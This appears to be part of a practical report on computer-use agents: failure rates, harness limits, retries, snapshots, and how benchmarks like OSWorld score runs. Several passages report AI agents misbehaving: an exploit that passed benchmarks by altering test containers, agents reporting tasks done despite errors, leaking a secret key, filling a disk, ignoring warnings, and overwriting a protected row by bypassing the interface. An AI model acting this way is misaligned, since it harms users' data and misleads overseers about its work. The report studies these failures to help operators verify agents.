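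Small failure rates matter more in long jobs. Guan and colleagues calculate that a task with five essential interactions, each 80% reliable, succeeds completely only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An agent that enters 40 figures with 99% reliability each would get them all right only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). To get them all right 95% of the time, it would need about 99.87% reliability per figure. These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents sometimes notice a wrong entry, so the true success rates may be higher.

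In 11.6% of failed runs across five models, the agent didn't confirm its changes, for example by pressing Apply or Save. A separate analysis of one model put the figure at 20.0%. The agent was repeating the same action at the end of 55.8% of all failed runs, but the researchers treat this as a symptom of an underlying problem. For example, an agent might drag a slider back and forth because it can't judge how far to move it.

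Better information about the page helps a weak model considerably. GPT-5 mini scored 48.9% with screenshots alone and 83.1% when it also received the accessibility tree, a text description of the page's controls. A cluttered page reduced scores by an average of 14.3 points for agents using only screenshots and 0.2 points for those with the tree. However, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher with screenshots alone.

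### Longer workflows and larger screens

In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) tested agents at three screen resolutions on 136 simple tasks and 90 more complex ones, including some in imitations of Salesforce, SAP and Workday. The researchers work for UiPath, an automation company whose own agent came first.

| Agent | Simple, 1024 × 768 | Simple, 1080p | Simple, 4K | Complex, 1024 × 768 | Complex, 1080p | Complex, 4K |
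|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% | 11.9% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% | 17.9% | 28.4% | 11.9% |

These results compare different screens rather than repeated runs on the same screen, but they help explain why an agent that works on a developer's laptop can fail on an office monitor. Shrunken screenshots probably caused part of the drop at 4K, since Anthropic's service reduced oversized images before older models received them. A smaller virtual display avoids this, although UiPath's agent with GPT-5 did better on complex tasks at 1080p than at 1024 × 768.

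The drop from simple to complex tasks is harder to interpret. Cristescu and colleagues attribute it to fundamental limits in how agents remember, plan and keep track of progress, but length alone would explain much of it. People took an average of 5.6 steps on the simple tasks and 41.4 on the complex ones. If the GPT-5 agent's error rate per step stayed the same, its 91.2% success rate on simple tasks at 1080p would fall to about 51% on tasks that much longer. It scored 28.4%, so the complex tasks must have been harder in other ways too. They were also hard for people new to the software, whose success rate fell from 97.9% to 61.2%.

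The scores on the complex tasks are all multiples of 1/67, which suggests that they cover 67 tasks, not 90. They are also out of date as a measure of what agents can do, because the models date from 2025 and newer ones are much more capable. The types of error are more useful than the scores. In repetitive work, agents lost their place and repeated or skipped items. They also "corrected" text they were supposed to copy and invented values for fields that should have stayed empty. In the spreadsheet job, any of these errors could produce a sheet that looks complete but is wrong.

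### Limits and checks

A limit on steps, time or cost stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. OpenAI's examples use limits of six and 20 model responses, and Anthropic's sample loop stops after ten rounds by default. Those limits suit demonstrations, but people took about 75 steps on UI-CUBE's business-process tasks, so a low limit could end a good run before it finishes. The operator can set a better limit from the length of successful runs. If they take 40 to 60 actions, a limit of 100 leaves room for recovery. The harness can also stop the agent earlier if it repeats an action several times and the screen doesn't change.

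A limit can do harm when it interrupts work that should finish as a unit. If the agent has deleted yesterday's rows but has not yet entered today's, stopping it leaves the sheet empty, which is another reason to work on a copy. If a script is running, the harness must stop both the script and the client, then record how far the script got.

Checking the saved result catches missed clicks on Save and guards against an agent's unjustified confidence. Anthropic says Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking the results, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after each step, judge whether the step worked and try again if it did not. This helps, but the model is still judging its own work, and unsaved figures look the same on screen as saved ones. For the spreadsheet job, a separate program should open the saved file and compare every value with the source.

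A check exposes silent failures so that somebody can fix them, though it doesn't make the agent succeed more often. But a check that rejects "4,210" because it expects "4210" will trigger needless retries, and each retry could damage a correct sheet. Checking only for a file with the right name isn't enough either, because an empty file would pass.

### Retries that cannot pay twice

Retrying helps most when a failure is random, such as when a page loads slowly or the model makes an unlucky choice. It does little when the agent doesn't know how to do the task or keeps misreading an instruction. The researchers also relied on OSWorld's checkers to detect failures, so an operator needs a reliable check before automatic retries make sense.

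A safe retry on a local file starts from a fresh copy. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a more general precaution, in which a tool saves whatever it would need to reverse an action before carrying it out. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves the database's structure and contents. The paper notes that no comparable precaution exists for sending external mail or making a payment.

Suppose the agent clicks Pay and the bank accepts the payment, but the confirmation page fails to load. The driver reports an error, and a harness that retries automatically pays the invoice again. Before retrying, the harness should check the account's payments for the invoice number. If the payment is there, the job is done. If it is missing, it may only be delayed, so a person should decide whether to pay again.

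*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what the operator could restore or put right afterwards. By default, its control program asks a person before actions in the three classes that are hardest to undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes between actions an agent can reverse, actions it can only compensate for, such as following a mistaken notification with a cancellation, and final actions, such as completing a financial settlement. An operator can base a retry rule on this distinction: the harness may repeat reversible steps automatically, but it should check the outside system before repeating anything else.

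### Resuming from a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment partway through a task. If a program crashes or the agent loses its place in a long list, the agent can resume from the snapshot instead of starting again. For the spreadsheet job, the harness could take a snapshot after every ten rows.

In the controlled tests in *PrecogUI* (2026), agents needed recovery in 12.4% to 18.6% of runs and resumed successfully in about 70% to 73% of those, so recovery let roughly one run in ten resume. Some recoveries used a saved state, while others used only ordinary buttons such as Back and Close.

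A snapshot can preserve mistakes as well as progress. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent snapshot may contain a document that failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions. It is therefore better to check the completed rows before saving a snapshot.

The conversation must match the desktop too. If the harness restores a snapshot taken after row 20 but keeps a conversation that continues through row 30, the agent may continue at row 31 and leave ten rows empty. The harness should send the agent the new screenshot and a note listing the rows the file now contains.

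Restoring a desktop from a snapshot doesn't undo changes in outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that an agent often words its requests slightly differently after a restore, so an outside service treats them as new. The agent may then repeat a payment or grant access that somebody had since withdrawn. The survey's remedy is to keep a permanent record of irreversible actions and reuse the recorded result instead of repeating the action. That record has to be stored outside the snapshot, or restoring the desktop would erase it.

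### Handing over to a person

Asking the user can clear up an ambiguous instruction, which retrying often can't. In the OSWorld tests, adding a simulated user's explanation to retries raised Pass^3 by 7.5 points for GPT-5, 3.8 for Claude and 13.8 for Kimi. A real user's answer would probably help less, since the simulated user could see the checker's results. But a user needs only a few seconds to say whether "note" means a comment or speaker notes.

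The harness has to recognise when the model is asking a question. Anthropic's sample loop treats any reply without an action as the end of the task, so if Claude asks which of two sheets to use, the loop ends, and a program that doesn't check the reply may report success. OpenAI tells developers to pass such questions to the user before continuing. An unattended job should have a separate "needs an answer" status so that nobody mistakes a question for a finished task.

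A handover can also introduce errors, because the person may move a window or edit a cell while the agent waits. The harness should pause the agent's input until the person has finished, then take a new screenshot. A rented desktop may reach its time limit while the agent waits overnight for an answer, so the harness should save the work before asking.

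## How benchmarks decide that a task succeeded

The success rates in the previous section depend on checkers, the scripts or judges that decide whether a run succeeded. A checker can lower an agent's score by rejecting good work or raise it by accepting bad work.

### From snapshot to verdict

In one task from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the agent starts with a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc and must fill every blank cell in B1:E30 with the value from the cell above. Every run starts from the same screen because a configuration file specifies a snapshot of the VM, the files to copy into it and the programs to open.

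A task's set-up can go wrong before the agent does anything. In another task, the agent has to paste an image at the cursor's position in a document. The set-up script presses the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If LibreOffice Writer is still loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else, and the agent gets a different task from the one the checker tests for. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), in which XLANG Lab describes its repairs to its own benchmark, reports that timing problems like this spoiled the set-up of several tasks.

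The agent works until it declares the task done, declares it impossible or reaches the step limit. The benchmark then does some post-processing, such as bringing a window to the front or saving an open file. A "getter" function copies the spreadsheet out of the VM, and an evaluator function checks its contents and returns a score between 0 and 1. In other tasks, the getter reads browser cookies or looks up a changing fact online, such as a researcher's citation count. The evaluator checks only the final state, so filling the cells with a Python script earns the same score as using the mouse.

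Post-processing can make the test easier than real work. If the post-processing step saves the file, an agent that didn't save it can still pass. On an operator's own machine, the same agent's changes would be lost when the guest is discarded.

Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes one only by declaring it impossible. Xie and colleagues spent about an hour preparing each task's starting state and two hours writing and testing its check. They acknowledged that more work could further reduce wrong verdicts.

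### Good solutions that fail and tasks nobody can finish

By July 2025, XLANG Lab had received about 300 reports of problems, many of them about checks that were too strict. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by an empty line. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the empty line's spacing, but selecting them one at a time doesn't. Both results are correct, but the original check did not accept both. In another task, the makers had decided that changing VS Code's background was impossible, but agents found an extension that did it.

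Checks can also be too lenient. In one task, a user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the cells in a spreadsheet are too big. The check tests only whether the zoom level has fallen, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

Some benchmark tasks are unintentionally impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an OSWorld task that involves the battery percentage. Linux lists batteries and power adapters in /sys/class/power_supply, but that folder was empty on the supplied VM, so nothing the agent did could pass the check. An operator can create the same problem by testing a job on a laptop and then moving it to a VM.

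### An audit of 150 failures

To find out how often such faults produce a wrong verdict, Dong and colleagues examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct solutions rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (imitation websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
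| VisualWebArena (websites with visual tasks) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (ServiceNow) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

On OSWorld, 14.0% of the recorded failures were correct solutions that the check had rejected, and 3.5% (two runs) came from broken tasks. Both of those runs seem to be attempts at the battery task. WebArena's checks rejected correct answers because the text did not match. AssistantBench's tasks broke because of dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors.

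Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first judged all 150 runs from the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Without seeing any other labels, two groups of people then judged the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or its cause, and 30 on which they had agreed. Where the two groups disagreed, a majority vote decided. For the other 46 runs, the researchers used the label that both models had given.

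The measured rate of wrong verdicts depends considerably on who does the labelling. On the 104 runs that everyone judged, Claude considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, and one human group considered 20.2% wrong. Chance adds more uncertainty, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. Wrong verdicts are common enough to matter, but these figures are too uncertain to rank the five benchmarks.

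For the 122 genuine failures, Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that made the run fail:

- Planning accounted for 35.2%, including ignored requirements and plans that went round in circles.
- Execution accounted for 13.9%, mostly clicks on the wrong control and invalid commands.
- Verification accounted for 39.3%, including runs where the agent stopped too early or did not notice that an action had done nothing.

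The remaining 11.5% had another cause or an unclear one. In 36 of the runs, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page stayed the same.

This breakdown suggests that better clicking alone would fix only a minority of failures. It is a rough guide to current desktop agents because it combines all five benchmarks, and agreement between the two models on causes was only moderate. Most of the runs also came from a collection that used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

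### Correcting a score of 70%

Suppose an agent scores 70% on OSWorld, and the audit's OSWorld rates apply to it. Out of 100 tasks, it has 30 recorded failures. Of these, 14.0%, or 4.2 tasks, are really successes. Another 3.5%, or 1.05 tasks, are broken and should not count at all. The corrected score is

(70 + 0.14 × 30) ÷ (100 − 0.035 × 30) = 74.2 ÷ 98.95 ≈ 75%.

Adding five points to every published score would be wrong, mainly because Dong and colleagues audited only failures. If five of the agent's 70 passes were false successes, the corrected score would fall back to 70%.

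The share of an agent's failures that are wrongly recorded also depends on its ability. If one task in 100 is broken, it accounts for about 3% of failures for an agent that scores 70%, but 10% for one that scores 90%. The stratified OSWorld sample took equal numbers of runs from three agents, spread across types of application, so an application that caused few failures could count for more than it would in a random sample.

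Finally, the sample is small. With eight rejected successes in 57 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 25%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected score between 73% and 78%.

False successes are harder to count because nobody complains when a task passes. The best evidence that they matter comes from coding benchmarks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified still had tests that accepted wrong solutions, even though software developers had already screened the set. It also describes an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any tasks. This was possible because the tests ran in a container that the agent could alter, and the benchmarks accepted the output without verifying it.

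### What OSWorld's tasks contain

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reviewed OSWorld task by task after the 2025 repairs. Most tasks are small pieces of office work, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. The typical task needs about six actions, and only 12% need more than 20.

Almost half of the tasks need little or no use of a graphical interface. An agent can complete about 15% with only a terminal, and in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python packages for handling tables, even though its harness included no tool for running code.

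In a guest with a strict egress allow list, an agent could not download those packages. If the operator has also disabled the terminal, or the company's program has no file format that a script can edit, the agent has to do all the work with the mouse and keyboard. Operators can't predict from the overall OSWorld score how well it would do that.

Epoch AI counted serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the agent has to calculate a median price. The reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI got 25.27 from the same data. Many other instructions were merely ambiguous, such as one to "align" text boxes, which could mean aligning the text or the boxes.

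Scores are hard to compare over time because the test keeps changing under the same name. Epoch AI found that the July 2025 update altered most of the instructions and checks, although XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checks and reworded tasks only when necessary. Another 10% of the instructions have changed since then. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores rise even if the agents haven't improved.

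About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, which also change. One task asks for a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor, and its check looks for items at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, every agent will fail the check.

OpenAI's score of 38.1% in January 2025 therefore comes from a different version of the test than the 83.4% that *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports for Claude Opus 5. The gap is so large that better agents must explain much of it. But small gaps mean little, since Zhou and colleagues scored the same model nearly five points lower.

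### Scripts, model judges and people

Scripted checks remain common in desktop benchmarks. *OS-Omni*, published in November 2026, still uses scripts to check the final state. Another benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, scores many weighted checkpoints instead of giving a single verdict, according to Epoch AI. The alternatives to scripts are to have a model judge the run or a person review it.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts with a model judge on 120 desktop runs that people had also judged. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the model matched it on 95. The model did worse because serious mistakes can look tiny in a screenshot. For example, if an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the sheet still looks about right, but a script that reads the file finds the error. Both methods used the same checklist,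 so the comparison doesn't test whether the checklist covered everything the user wanted.

The scripts needed extensive repairs. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 easy tasks and compared the scripts' verdicts with a model's. They traced 76 disagreements to faults in the scripts and fixed 68 of them, which raised the scripts' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. They also left out 17 tasks that scripts could not fully check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram appears to connect the right two boxes. A benchmark that relies on scripts therefore tends to omit work whose quality depends on how it looks.

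Model judges vary widely in accuracy. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with human labels on 140 web runs. In the table, a false success is a failed run that the judge marked as successful, and a missed success is a successful run that the judge marked as failed.

| Judge | Model | False successes | Missed successes |
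|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

Running both older judges on a stronger model made them stricter, but they then failed many more good runs. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier did better, mostly because of its design. It writes its criteria from the task alone, before it receives the run, so it cannot fit them to what the agent did. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run. It searches separately for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.

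The researchers developed their judge on these 140 runs, so 1% is probably optimistic. On a second set of 106 runs, it passed 8% of the failures and missed 31% of the successes. For a payroll job, this is still a much better balance than WebVoyager's original judge offers, because a person can check a missed success in a few minutes, while a false success could lead to the wrong people being paid.

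Model judges are also poor at recognising impossible tasks. Wang and colleagues had people label desktop runs step by step, then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to do the same. On a 100-point scale, the model scored 94.3 to the people's 97.6 at judging whether the agent had completed each part of a task, but 61.9 to their 91.6 at judging whether a part was feasible. It labelled only 5.1% of cases infeasible, compared with 15.3% for people. A judge like this could easily blame the agent for failing the battery task. *CUAAudit* (2026) also found that five models judging desktop runs on macOS, Windows and Linux became less accurate in complex environments, and that even the good ones often disagreed.

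Human review is the usual standard for measuring the other two methods, but reviewers also disagree with each other. When Rosset and colleagues' reviewers judged whether web runs had succeeded, their agreement measured only 0.53 to 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly always because it revealed a failure they had missed.

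In contrast, Wang and colleagues' reviewers scored 0.94 on whether a step completed its part of the task. The reviewers were trained, each part was narrowly defined, and Wang and colleagues had removed tasks with unclear goals. Labelling every step took five to 20 hours per task, while the model judge cost less than a dollar per run. A person would need far less time to check only the finished result.

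### Testing a checker on one's own task

An operator with one spreadsheet job can write a better check for it than a benchmark can for each of its hundreds of tasks, but should test the checking script before trusting it. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in a simulated organisation, uses a task only after a correct run passes every check. It also tries about seven deliberately wrong approaches, each of which must fail the checks designed to catch it.

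For the spreadsheet job, the operator can complete one evening's sheet by hand and confirm that it passes. A second correct version, with the numbers formatted differently, should pass too. The operator can then damage several copies:

- the original sheet with no changes
- a sheet with one figure a row too low
- a sheet with the last row missing
- a sheet with two figures in one cell
- a sheet with the right figures but an altered formula elsewhere.

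All five should fail. A script that checks only the new figures will miss the altered formula. Comparing the whole file with a copy from before the run catches unexpected changes.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues add two tests of the checking script. First, the operator can remove one part of the script at a time and see whether any damaged sheet now passes. If none does, the examples never tested that part. Second, the script should give the same verdict each time when run three times on the same file. The script should also run outside the guest, where the agent cannot alter it.

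Zhang, Bai and colleagues built a system in which a coding agent writes the script. Its scripts' agreement with official verdicts, measured on a scale like kappa, ranged from 0.79 on customer-service tasks to 0.47 on terminal tasks. Across the systems they compared, the scripts erred mainly by rejecting correct work. A generated script therefore needs the same tests, with extra attention to whether it accepts valid alternative solutions.

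A model judge makes more sense when appearance matters, such as the layout of a slide. Screenshots are essential because they show the judge the result. When Dong and colleagues removed them, one of their two models found only eight rejected successes instead of 14. The judge also needs an option for uncertain cases. *CoworkerBench* requires its judge to quote evidence for every ruling, uses a program to confirm that each quotation exists, and leaves a run unscored if the judge can't decide.

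Before relying on the judge, the operator should compare its verdicts with a person's on runs of the actual job, including runs the judge passed. Even if 30 passes include no false successes, the true rate of false successes among passes could be as high as about 10% (3 ÷ 30, at the 95% confidence level).

A person reviewing a run needs written criteria and the saved file as well as the screenshots. If two people review the same runs, they should record their verdicts before discussing them. Where they disagree, the task instruction may be ambiguous and need rewriting.

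## What existing tests leave unmeasured

Even a reliable checker covers only the tasks in its benchmark. The typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes in an open-source program on Linux. An operator may need an hour's work done in Windows, on a machine with years of accumulated files. Newer benchmarks test some of these conditions, usually one at a time.

### Work that takes a person hours

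*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to learn the rules from a PDF, find the receipts in a mailbox, match them against bank records and take the employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask a simulated user before submitting anything. The researchers host their own imitations of 31 websites, including the mailbox and the bank, so every run starts from the same state.

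Workflows have an average of about 27 checkpoints. The strict score counts only workflows in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of credit earned. Epoch AI charts the strict score, but Steel, the browser-rental firm, ranks agents by the partial score on its leaderboard. The same agent's score on Epoch AI's site can therefore be half its score on Steel's.

In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from a company that helped to build the benchmark, has since listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% and 77.7%. On the workflows it didn't finish, Opus 5 earned an average of

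(77.7 − 44.3) ÷ (100 − 44.3) ≈ 60%

of the credit. An expense claim that is 60% right is of little use if the wrong part is the amount, so the strict score is the better guide to unattended work.

Zhou and colleagues tested the same models on the original OSWorld, on a version they call OSWorld 2.1 and on Windows, mostly with one run per task.

| Model | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.1 | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
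| Claude Opus 5 | 78.7% | 63.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.3% | 43.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 38.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 59.2% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B (open-weight) | 50.5% | 1.4% | 41.3% |

The OSWorld 2.1 column almost certainly gives partial credit, so the 12 to 16 points that the two leading models lose there understate how much worse they do when the work becomes far longer. The test covered 99 of the 108 workflows, so with one run each, a single completed workflow would be worth 1.0%, yet six models scored above zero but below that. Opus 5's 63.1% is also close to the partial scores that Snorkel AI lists for it at the same medium effort (60.5% and 64.9%), and far above the strict ones (25.3% and 33.0%). The Opus 5 figure to compare with 78.7% is therefore probably about 30%.

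The leaderboards identify releases by date, 24 June and 8 August 2026, and it is also unclear which of them "2.1" corresponds to, if either. Steel notes that the two releases differ in tasks and grading, so the scores in the "2.1" column are best compared only with each other.

The open-weight models did far worse on the long workflows. None exceeded 3% in the main runs, and the best result with reasoning switched on was 3.2%. All have 32 billion parameters or fewer, which makes them the easiest for an operator to run on its own hardware. The harness may be part of the reason for the low scores, since it kept at most five screenshots for these models and the full history for the others. Larger open models did somewhat better in Yuan and colleagues' tests. MiniMax M3 and Kimi 2.6 each earned about 22% of the credit, though they completed only five of the 108 workflows.

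In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The agents failed because they dropped requirements, overlooked messages that arrived during the work, guessed instead of asking the user and submitted without checking, but rarely because they missed clicks. They spent less than 7% of their steps recovering from errors or repairing them.

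Even among workflows that take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. In one, a pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page. The model locates the close button correctly in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the driver clicks. A test in which the screen changes only when the agent acts can't reveal this problem.

### Windows, Macs and specialist programs

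Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by nine points on Windows, or about 12 of the test's 138 tasks. Each task was run only once, so this is weak evidence that Astra is worse on Windows, although two older OpenAI models also outscored it. The more useful result is that the leading models can operate Windows at all, with scores not far below their Linux ones.

There is much less evidence for macOS. None of the 12 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues brought together runs on a Mac. *CUAAudit* included some Mac runs, but Apple's licence terms probably make large Mac tests awkward. For an operator who needs a Mac program, good Linux and Windows scores are a reason to try an agent, but not an estimate of its success rate.

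Existing tests cover the web version of Microsoft Office better. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. This is encouraging for the spreadsheet job, but the few remaining errors were mostly values misread from the screen, and the models usually still reported the work as done. With code tools instead of the browser, the top models scored about two points higher for a third to a half of the cost.

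Operating Excel is also only part of spreadsheet work. MBABench 2.0, which Snorkel AI lists, has 101 expert-written tasks in building financial models, and the best agent passes 15.8% of them. The leading entries use coding harnesses such as Codex, so the difficulty probably comes more from the finance than from operating Excel's interface.

Agents' Last Exam covers long professional workflows in many fields. GPT-6.2 Astra leads version 1.1 with 47.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. OpenAI had earlier reported 59.3% for the older GPT-6 Astra, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. The bigger problem for a computer-use operator is that only 34% of the public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, according to Yuan and colleagues. If that share still holds, an agent could score 47.5% without passing any of those tasks.

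Dong and colleagues list narrower benchmarks for some professions, covering healthcare administration, computer-aided design, scientific instruments and creative production. They point out that an action in such specialized software can look right and still break a later step. In one of the long OSWorld workflows, for example, the agent reads an engineering drawing and models a support bracket in FreeCAD, a design program. The finished bracket looks reasonable, but its geometry is wrong, and a person glancing at the screen would probably miss the error.

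Personal computers add a difficulty because the agent must navigate someone's files and accounts. MyPCBench tests agents on a personalised desktop with consistent contents. Its tasks are fairly short, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 taking about 46 steps on average, compared with 253 in OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld 2.0 workflows also come with a consistent user profile. Neither benchmark can reproduce a particular operator's clutter, such as five spreadsheets with nearly the same name.

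### How long a run takes

A success rate does not show how long an agent takes. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per workflow and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. Astra also earned more partial credit, 72.6% compared with Sol's 65.7%. The simulations covered only workflows that need no internet access, so live websites and a slow company network could add to these times.

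The agent's 40 minutes is well below the 1.6 hours that a person typically needs on the full set. But this comparison overstates the time saved, because the agent often leaves part of the work missing or wrong, and someone then has to find out which part.

The harness can account for much of a run's time. Yuan and colleagues' harness paused for three seconds after every action. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per workflow when taking one action at a time, so the pauses alone took about 16 minutes, longer than the whole session in Steel's code example. Batching actions cut Opus 4.8's average from 191 turns to 103, and the agent completed slightly more workflows.

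Long runs are also expensive. The same tests cost about $72 per workflow with Opus 4.8 and $26 with GPT-5.5. Dividing by the strict scores gives about $350 and $196 per completed workflow. According to Steel, an agent from Simular has since completed 28.25% of the workflows at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed workflow. These figures exclude the time people spend sorting out unfinished workflows.

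### The same model in another harness

Published scores reflect both the model and the harness. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists official results from WeaveBench, a benchmark of 114 tasks that mix graphical and command-line work.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic's) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI's) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
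| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Claude completed three times as many tasks in Anthropic's harness as in OpenAI's, and GPT-5.5 did more than twice as well in OpenAI's as in Anthropic's. Either model can therefore lead by more than 20 points, depending on the harness. A developer who writes their own harness could get results anywhere in this range, or below it.

Ma and colleagues also built a harness for long tasks that separates doing the work from deciding whether it is done. One instance of the model, the manager, keeps a list of what remains. A second carries out one subtask in a fresh conversation. A third, the auditor, inspects the result but is not allowed to change it, and the manager ticks off only what the auditor confirms. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine of the 108 OSWorld workflows with this harness, compared with three in the official test. The new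 harness also gave the model a command line, so the auditing may not account for all of the improvement.

Opus 4.7's score rose from 20.0% to 34.3% on a smaller selection of tasks. The paper gives the number of tasks as 34, but the percentages fit 7 and 12 out of 35, a difference of only five tasks. The idea still suits the spreadsheet job, where misread figures are the most likely error and the agent tends to report success even when it has made one.

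Published scores are often impossible to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues found that most earlier scores came without a runnable script, so they offered their own scores as a reference and did not claim to have reproduced the others. In their tests, GPT-5.5 scored 33.2% on OSWorld 2.1 at the highest effort they tried, while Yuan and colleagues reported a partial score of 49.5% for the same model. Differences in the release, the harness or both could explain the gap.

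The scores for newer models have the same problem. Steel records the conditions behind each one.

| Model | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | Offline workflows only, best result at any effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Not listed | Average of five runs |
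| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not listed | Offline workflows only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Offline workflows only, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own harness |

One score is an average of five runs and the other is the best of three, so the 1.4-point gap between Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon doesn't show which model is better. Snorkel AI's leaderboard also has two entries for Opus 5, both at maximum effort with batched actions, with strict scores of 44.3% and 31.4%. Neither entry is labeled with the release it used.

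### Damage that a good score can hide

Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% when Wang and colleagues graded more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld's checks of the end result. But an agent can complete every subgoal and still damage something that no subgoal covers.

Yuan and colleagues added checks for side effects to some of their workflows. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-sharing service, along with a file that contained a secret key. Another noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. A third kept killing LibreOffice and ignoring its warnings about recovering documents. The benchmark reports these checks separately from task completion, so a run that leaks the key can still get full marks for the task.

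The researchers also reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents extracted an application's hidden data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Bypassing the interface isn't always harmful, and OpenAI recommends scripts for repetitive work, but a script can skip a warning that a person would have seen or edit a file in a way the program wouldn't allow. In a purchasing workflow, for example, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row by editing the workbook's underlying code.

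Newer models seem to be more careful. OpenAI tested several on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, using the same kind of harness for each. Bad outcomes occurred in 22.0% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.5% with Claude Opus 5, 9.5% with Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. The test is internal, so other researchers can't repeat it, and the rates don't apply to ordinary office work because the tasks were deliberately difficult.

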